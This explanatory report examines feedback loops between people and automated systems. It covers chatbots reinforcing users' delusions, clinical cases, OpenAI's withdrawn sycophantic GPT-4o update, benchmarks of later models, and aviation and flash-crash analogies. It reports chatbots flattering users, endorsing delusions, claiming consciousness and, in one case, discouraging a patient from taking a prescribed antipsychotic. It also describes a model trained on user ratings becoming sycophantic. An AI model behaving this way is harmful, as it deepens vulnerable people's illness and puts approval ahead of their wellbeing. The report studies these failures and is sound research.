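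The errors could also distort the estimates of influence. The labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so a wild claim by the chatbot might have made the model more likely to label an ambiguous reply from the user, such as "exactly", as delusional. The statistical analysis would count this as the chatbot influencing the user, because it treats every label as correct.

That analysis predicts the *log-odds* that a message endorses a delusion. The odds are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. For the user's messages, the equation is

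log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the person's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. The β terms measure the strength of each path. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each z fades over time and rises with new delusional messages:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t−1) + u(t))

Here u is the number of new delusional messages, and λ is the rate at which influence decays. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns the influenced party takes before half the influence is gone. The table gives the estimates and the effect they imply for a single delusional message.

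| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Added log-odds, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

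The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger but fades faster. The decay rates are 1.51 for the user's influence and 0.86 for the chatbot's, so the two are equal when

5.68e^(−1.51t) = 1.25e^(−0.86t)

This gives t = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. So the user's message has the larger effect on the other party's first two turns, and the chatbot's message has the larger effect from the third turn on.

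A delusional message from the user multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, while one from the chatbot multiplied the odds for the user's next message by about 1.7. On the third turn, the odds increased by only 6% and 10%, respectively. Over all later turns, one delusional message from the user still affected the chatbot more than one from the chatbot affected the user. But the chatbot's average influence on the user (0.38) was higher than the user's on the chatbot (0.24), because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages.

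As described earlier, the model fit significantly worse without the path from chatbot to user. This favours influence in both directions over a chatbot that simply echoes the user, although removing the path changed the average prediction little. The chatbot's estimated effect on users varied only moderately between people (mean 1.25, standard deviation 0.62), but 19 people are too few to measure this variation well.

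### The chatbot's influence on its own replies

The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, it added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusion, compared with 0.39 for the influence of the user's earlier messages on their later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven.

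The chatbots' influence on their own later messages mattered most because each delusional message had a lasting effect and the chatbots sent many of them. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier claims. After it has claimed to be conscious, it is more likely to write a reply that fits the claim than one that retracts it. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user gives it a push. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

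Some of this apparent influence may come from the topic of conversation. The analysis sets a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Someone might discuss a cosmic awakening in one conversation and a tax form in another. Delusional messages would then cluster in the first conversation even if no message affected another, and the analysis would count much of that clustering as self-influence.

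The estimates also allow a rough calculation of the loop gain, since adding a small amount x to the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)x. Suppose something permanently raised the chatbot's share of delusional messages by 10 percentage points from its average. Allowing for self-influence, the user's share would rise by about 2 points, which would raise the chatbot's by a little under 4. This gain of less than 0.4 means an average disturbance would slowly die away. But the gain rises as delusions become more common. When half of the chatbot's messages endorse delusions, its self-influence alone is enough to stop a small increase from fading.

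A conversation also has to last long enough for influence to build up. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages. When either side expressed such interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot probably also talk longer.

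These results don't show how often chatbots worsen delusions. The participants had come forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group, such as similar people whose chatbot had disagreed with them. The analysis counts only endorsements, so it cannot estimate what effect a correction would have had.

Unmeasured causes could also affect the results, as with any test based on Granger causality. For example, a user might become manic over an evening, and the chatbot's replies might reflect this without contributing to it. The labels describe what people wrote, which is not always what they believed.

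### Two cases

Case reports add medical histories and outside events that the statistical model leaves out. Pierre and colleagues reviewed the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The conversation then developed as follows:

1. She gave the chatbot more details about him and pressed it to "unlock" information.
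2. It replied that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.
3. She became increasingly convinced that he had left a digital persona she could talk to.
4. The chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

Several hours later, she entered a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with treatment, and she went home after a week. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form the delusion and was not just its subject. They also point to other risk factors, including lack of sleep and prescribed stimulants.

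Three months later, after more lost sleep and a change of medication, the delusion returned. ChatGPT was now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it gave her little encouragement. This relapse is the closest the case comes to a test of whether the delusion depends on the chatbot's encouragement, and it supports the rival view. But it is a poor test, because she had already formed the belief once and her medication had changed.

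*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the full transcript of one conversation between GPT-4o and a man in his thirties. He had become manic after taking several drugs and had slept for about five hours in six nights. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed, but then added that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness".

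He asked the chatbot what mania was, probably after he had reached the emergency department. It replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. The question might have led him to doubt his beliefs, but the answer gave him a reason to think he was well. The chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he declined it, citing the chatbot's advice.

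That refusal is better evidence of influence than agreement in the transcript, because it involves a decision outside the conversation. It does not show that the chatbot caused the illness. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient recovered over the following weeks under a care plan that restricted his use of chatbots, but he also received other treatment and stopped taking psychedelics.

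### How often doctors record such cases

Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so case reports can't show how common a problem is. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis, or about 13 in every 100,000. This is probably an undercount, because the search could find a case only if a clinician had mentioned AI in the notes.

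The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and they classified only three as new symptoms in a previously healthy person. These judgements fit a position between the two views, in which chatbots mostly worsen illnesses that have already begun. The researchers placed no cases in the category closest to a folie à deux, in which a person and a chatbot develop delusions together through dialogue, but clinical notes seldom contain the conversations needed to recognise this.

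For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the psychosis patients whose use of AI was unrelated to their symptoms. People may be especially vulnerable early in an illness, though doctors may also ask more questions at a first episode. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits that model's reputation for sycophancy, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing.

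### A slower loop through training

Users can also influence later versions of a chatbot, because developers train models on users' ratings. In April 2025, such training helped produce a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies with several *reward signals*, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the reply. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

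OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Such trials also measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of signal it had used in training. A fault that pleased users could therefore get through both training and testing.

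OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

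OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' approval can change the next version of a model, which randomised studies of sycophancy have mostly not tested. But it covers only one cycle of the feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the model before training another on the reactions to it. OpenAI also didn't report how much of the change came from the ratings, so the account cannot be used to estimate a loop gain.

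In this episode, OpenAI could break the loop on its own by restoring the old model for everyone. Individual users could do little about the change except leave or rate replies differently. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### What researchers have measured in later models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave later models each excerpt, ending with one of the user's messages, and had another language model score the reply for delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. These behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the scored replies from the original conversations and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4.

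That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%, although it had written most of the original replies. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure, and it is still large. Newer models did not always do better, however. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%.

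These excerpts already contain the earlier chatbot's delusional replies, so the test also measures whether a model can break with what seem to be its own past messages. GPT-5.4 usually could, but an extra 100 messages of history raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days. The messages followed a stressed, isolated user from odd experiences into psychosis. The table shows when some of the models began to treat the user's problem as a possible illness and how often they advised the user to take a break from the chatbot.

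| Model | First treated as possible illness | Days advising a break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

A model could recognise the problem without suggesting that the user step away. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, came to treat the user as ill but still presented itself as the source of help. By contrast, Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 premature. The study did not include a healthy user with a few odd worries, so it cannot show how often the more cautious models would raise a false alarm. It also tested each model in only one conversation.

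*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o and referred users to outside help more appropriately. However, ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Reducing sycophancy can also have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

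The replayed logs and the 30-day script both fix the user's messages in advance, so they measure how the chatbot responds without letting its replies change what the user says next. A model that scores well should give a delusion less support, but how much this helps depends on how the user reacts, for example by reconsidering the belief, arguing, or moving to a more agreeable chatbot.

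## Accident investigations in aviation and financial trading

Chat logs record only what each party wrote. Air accident investigators usually have more data, because an aircraft's recorders log the pilots' control movements, the computers' commands and the aircraft's motion, all timed by a single clock. Financial exchanges keep a similar log of orders and trades.

These records can contradict the accounts of the people involved. In April 1995, an Airbus A320 rolled from side to side for 30 seconds while approaching Washington National Airport in gusty wind. The captain reported a roll of 30 degrees that he had not commanded. But the recorder showed rolls of about 15 degrees, control surfaces that worked normally, and 12 large, rapid movements of the captain's sidestick. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes the case as a *pilot-involved oscillation*,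 in which the pilot's attempts to correct a swinging motion help to sustain it.

Most of the machines in these investigations ran fixed control programs, not learning AI, so their delays and limits can't be used to estimate how a chatbot or an AI agent would behave. The investigations do show more generally how two sensible responses can combine to produce a bad outcome, and what kind of record is needed to establish that they did.

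### How a pilot adapts to the machine

To predict an oscillation, engineers must know the pilot's response rule, but pilots change that rule to suit the aircraft. The engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues found a pattern in these changes using laboratory tasks. In these tasks, a person moved a stick to keep an error shown on a screen as close to zero as possible.

In one task, the stick set how fast the controlled signal moved, and an experienced instructor pilot moved the stick in proportion to the error, about 0.14 seconds late. In another, the stick set the signal's acceleration, so the signal kept moving after the pilot centred the stick. Here the same pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. When the stick set the signal's position directly, a less trained person built up the correction gradually for as long as the error lasted.

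In each case the person supplied what the machine lacked, so the two together behaved in much the same way. If m is the aircraft's position, e is the error and τ is the total delay, then

dm/dt = ω × e(t − τ)

This is the *crossover model*. ω measures how strongly the pair corrects an error. If ω is 2 per second, an error of 3 degrees leads to a correction of 6 degrees a second, τ seconds later. After a disturbance, the error dies away without overshooting if ωτ is at most about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the error swings back and forth but still dies away, and above 1.57 the swings grow. The pair therefore becomes unstable when ω exceeds 11.2 per second with a delay of 0.14 seconds, or 3.7 per second with a delay of 0.43 seconds.

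A flight test shows how delay affects a real pilot. The pilot had to hover a helicopter beside a board on a vehicle that moved 100 metres in 20 seconds. With the helicopter's normal delay of 90 milliseconds, control was imperfect but did not tend to oscillate. When the researchers added another 100 milliseconds, it clearly tended to oscillate, and the pilot's rating worsened from 5 to 7 on a scale where 10 is worst. The National Research Council cautions that some of this effect may have come from the helicopter's motion moving the pilot's arm.

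The crossover model fits a trained person doing one steady task, but it is much less useful for predicting when a particular aircraft will get into trouble. Bachelder and Aponso write in *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* that there is still no reliable quantitative method for predicting this.

### When a control surface can't keep up

Delay can also appear suddenly in mid-flight. Every control surface has a maximum speed at which it can move, called its *rate limit*. A surface that has reached this limit lags behind the pilot's commands, and the lag grows as the pilot moves the stick further and faster.

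The prototype YF-22 fighter had this problem in April 1992. When the pilot raised the landing gear about 40 feet above a runway, the control software switched to settings that made the aircraft far more sensitive to the stick. The aircraft pitched up and down four or five times, taking about 1.5 seconds per cycle, and hit the ground, though the pilot escaped. To swing smoothly by 20 degrees in each direction at that pace, the tail would have had to move at up to 84 degrees a second, but its limit was 60, which allowed swings of only about 14 degrees. A modest increase in the pilot's movements was therefore enough to introduce a delay in the tail's response.

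Testing an aircraft in small steps may not reveal such a threshold. In one trial, an F-14 approached a tanker to refuel with its tail deliberately slowed from 35 to 10 degrees a second. It handled well until it was about five feet from the fuel hose, but on contact it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Data from a later attempt suggested that the trouble came from a change in what the pilot was aiming at. Until the last few feet, he had been keeping formation with the tanker's fuselage. He then began aiming at the basket on the end of the hose, which required precision to within inches, and his stick movements became three times as large.

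Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen, a Saab fighter that relays the pilot's commands electronically, crashed twice after such interactions. On 2 February 1989, test pilot Lars Rådeström was landing the prototype after its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, according to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum. FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), issued to the company's staff the same day, reports that the aircraft touched down at Linköping, yawed and overturned. Rådeström had only minor injuries. The National Research Council, which dates the accident to 1990, lists it as a pilot-involved oscillation with a rate limit or some more complex change in the aircraft's response.

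The control system had caused concern before the crash. A Swedish parliamentary commission later concluded that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the system's problems, according to FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994).

In 1993 another Gripen crashed during a display over Stockholm. The pilot rolled the wings level so aggressively that the control surfaces reached their limits. The delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitching response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800, and he ejected after 5.9 seconds. If the pilot's own delay was 0.2 seconds, the total went from 0.3 seconds to 1.0, and the crossover model's limit on ω fell from 5.2 to 1.6. To remain stable, he would have had to correct less than a third as hard, just as the aircraft stopped doing what he wanted. (This is only a rough guide, because the aircraft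 finally pitched up instead of continuing to oscillate.)

### Whose fault is an oscillation?

Engineers used to call these events "pilot-induced oscillations". The National Research Council replaced "induced" with "involved" to remove the presumption that the pilot was to blame. The council treated the pilot and the aircraft as one system, because the aircraft would normally be stable without the pilot's inputs, and the pilot would have nothing to correct if the aircraft responded as expected.

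A 1960 flight of the T-38, a training jet, supports this view. The aircraft's automatic stabiliser began to oscillate slightly while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the stabiliser off and took over, and within about one cycle the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g. The swings grew to 8 g, close to what the aircraft was designed to withstand, and ended when he stopped trying to control it. Breaking the feedback between pilot and aircraft in either direction would have stopped the swings, but a pilot can't safely let go of the stick 40 feet above a runway.

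A joint outcome doesn't imply equal responsibility, however. The National Research Council concluded that most severe cases result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, which mislead the pilot into making matters worse. Designers also have years to change the aircraft, far longer than the seconds a pilot has to react.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes second by second what the pilots and the software did.

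The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It operated during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the angle of the horizontal tail (the *trim*) to bring the nose down. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high.

At 06:25:27 local time, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS began to lower the nose. The captain used a switch to trim it back up, which reset the system. About five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS acted again because the sensor still showed the nose too high. The software trimmed the nose down 26 times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight.

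The captain was responding to what the aircraft did, but his corrections could not remove the error that MCAS was responding to. The two therefore never settled, although the aircraft did not go out of control for more than five minutes. The recorded trim stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units through the first 21 activations. The report's timings add up to about 96 seconds of automatic nose-down trim and 122 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew.

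At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had spent much of the flight talking to air traffic control and looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. He trimmed the nose up to 5.4 units.

| Next activation | Automatic nose-down trim (seconds) | First officer's nose-up trim (seconds) | Recorded trim (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
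| 06:31:15 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

The last trim value is from before the pilot's final correction. He was also pulling on the control column with up to 93 pounds of force, but he trimmed for only 10 seconds, while the software trimmed for 23. By 06:31:46, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

MCAS followed the same rule before and after the handover, but the human response changed, and so did the result. This is strong evidence that the crash was a joint outcome, though it doesn't show that the first officer was mainly to blame. KNKT found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned the system. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that KNKT investigators told the victims' families that MCAS had been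 approved on incorrect assumptions. KNKT's report examines assumptions about how quickly a crew would recognise such a fault and how they would trim against it. The system's safety therefore depended partly on how its designers assumed people would respond. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a false reading from the same type of sensor, which makes it harder to attribute the first crash to one crew.

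The previous evening's crew, flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, broke the loop by switching off the electric trim and landed safely in Jakarta. The crew of flight 610 also interrupted the loop, apparently without realising. The first long nose-down adjustment began when the flaps first retracted fully, three minutes before the main series, and the captain then asked for the flaps to be extended. The repeated MCAS activations began only when the flaps were fully retracted again. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of that second retraction.

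In a 1994 crash at Nagoya, automation also trimmed an aircraft against the pilot's inputs, but it was not acting on false sensor data as MCAS had been. The pilot of a China Airlines Airbus accidentally selected the mode for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The crew then switched on the autopilot, which trimmed the nose up to climb while the pilot pushed it down to land. When he finally disconnected the autopilot and tried to climb, the aircraft pitched up to 52.6 degrees and stalled.

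### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. It focused on a sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

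The seller used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the seller had combined manual orders with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers, but they soon began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the combined selling pushed the price down by about 3%. The fast traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. In 14 seconds the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

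Every resale counted as trading volume, so the selling program responded by selling faster. If each contract it sold led to n trades in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09n contracts. The loop gain is therefore 0.09n, which exceeds 1 when n is more than about 11. The program's rule would have been sensible if high volume had meant that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. As with the Amazon booksellers' programs, the result depended on how the other parties responded.

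At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, according to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, and the E-mini's price began to recover soon afterwards. Because the programs trade many times a second, five seconds was long enough to break the chain of resales and give other buyers time to arrive.

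The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, but we can't test what would have happened without it. The pause also applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and a few traded for a cent. Regulators then introduced a rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

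### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the emphasis on one sale. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running, and that the market was already deteriorating. During their investigation, the regulators had said that the fall in S&P 500 futures might have been a result of the market turmoil rather than its trigger, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

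The market was under stress that day, but the sale's share of volume is a poor measure of its effect because the fast traders' resales inflated the total. If a program sells 100 contracts and other traders resell each one nine times, the program accounts for only 10% of the volume, even though all the selling pressure came from it.

In a study published in 2017, the economist Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues analysed transaction records from that day and the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The same response rules that worked on an ordinary day could therefore contribute to a crash when a large seller was also responding to volume.

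In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Even if his orders added to the selling pressure, the feedback between the other programs could have been just as important. Asking which party caused the crash is also different from asking which change would have prevented it, and several changes might have done so.

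### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome and can study a recording at leisure to find the one action that would have saved the aircraft. The National Research Council observes that pilots typically can't find and carry out such an action in real time. The pilots of flight 610 had several warnings at once, frequent radio calls and no training on MCAS. Switching off the electric trim looks obvious in hindsight because another crew had done it.

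Accident reports also don't reliably show how often feedback goes wrong. Almost every aircraft with electronically relayed controls had at least one adverse interaction with a pilot during development, but few such interactions were reported in service. The National Research Council called this a "curious disconnect". Manufacturers may have found and fixed the faults before delivery. But they also remove the detailed test recorders, and airline pilots may blame an oscillation on their own flying and not report it.

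The A320 case shows how such events can go unnoticed. About ten similar incidents had occurred before the one in Washington, and Airbus had developed a software change to reduce the problem. But no authority had required the change, and the airline had not installed it.

Human skill can also hide a flaw. The first five test pilots to land the Boeing 777 had no difficulty, but an oscillation appeared on the 35th test landing. Test pilots adapt quickly and may compensate for a fault without noticing it. A developer who tests an AI agent only with experienced users could miss problems for the same reason.

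Investigating an incident between AI agents would require a comparable record of what each agent received, what it did and when. Investigators from outside the company would also help. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update gives a useful sequence of events, but OpenAI was investigating itself and chose what to publish.

The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before Lion Air 610 reported some malfunctions after landing. They did not mention that the captain's control column had been shaking to warn of a stall, or that they had switched off the electric trim to keep control. Investigators reconstructed both facts only because the aircraft crashed the next morning.
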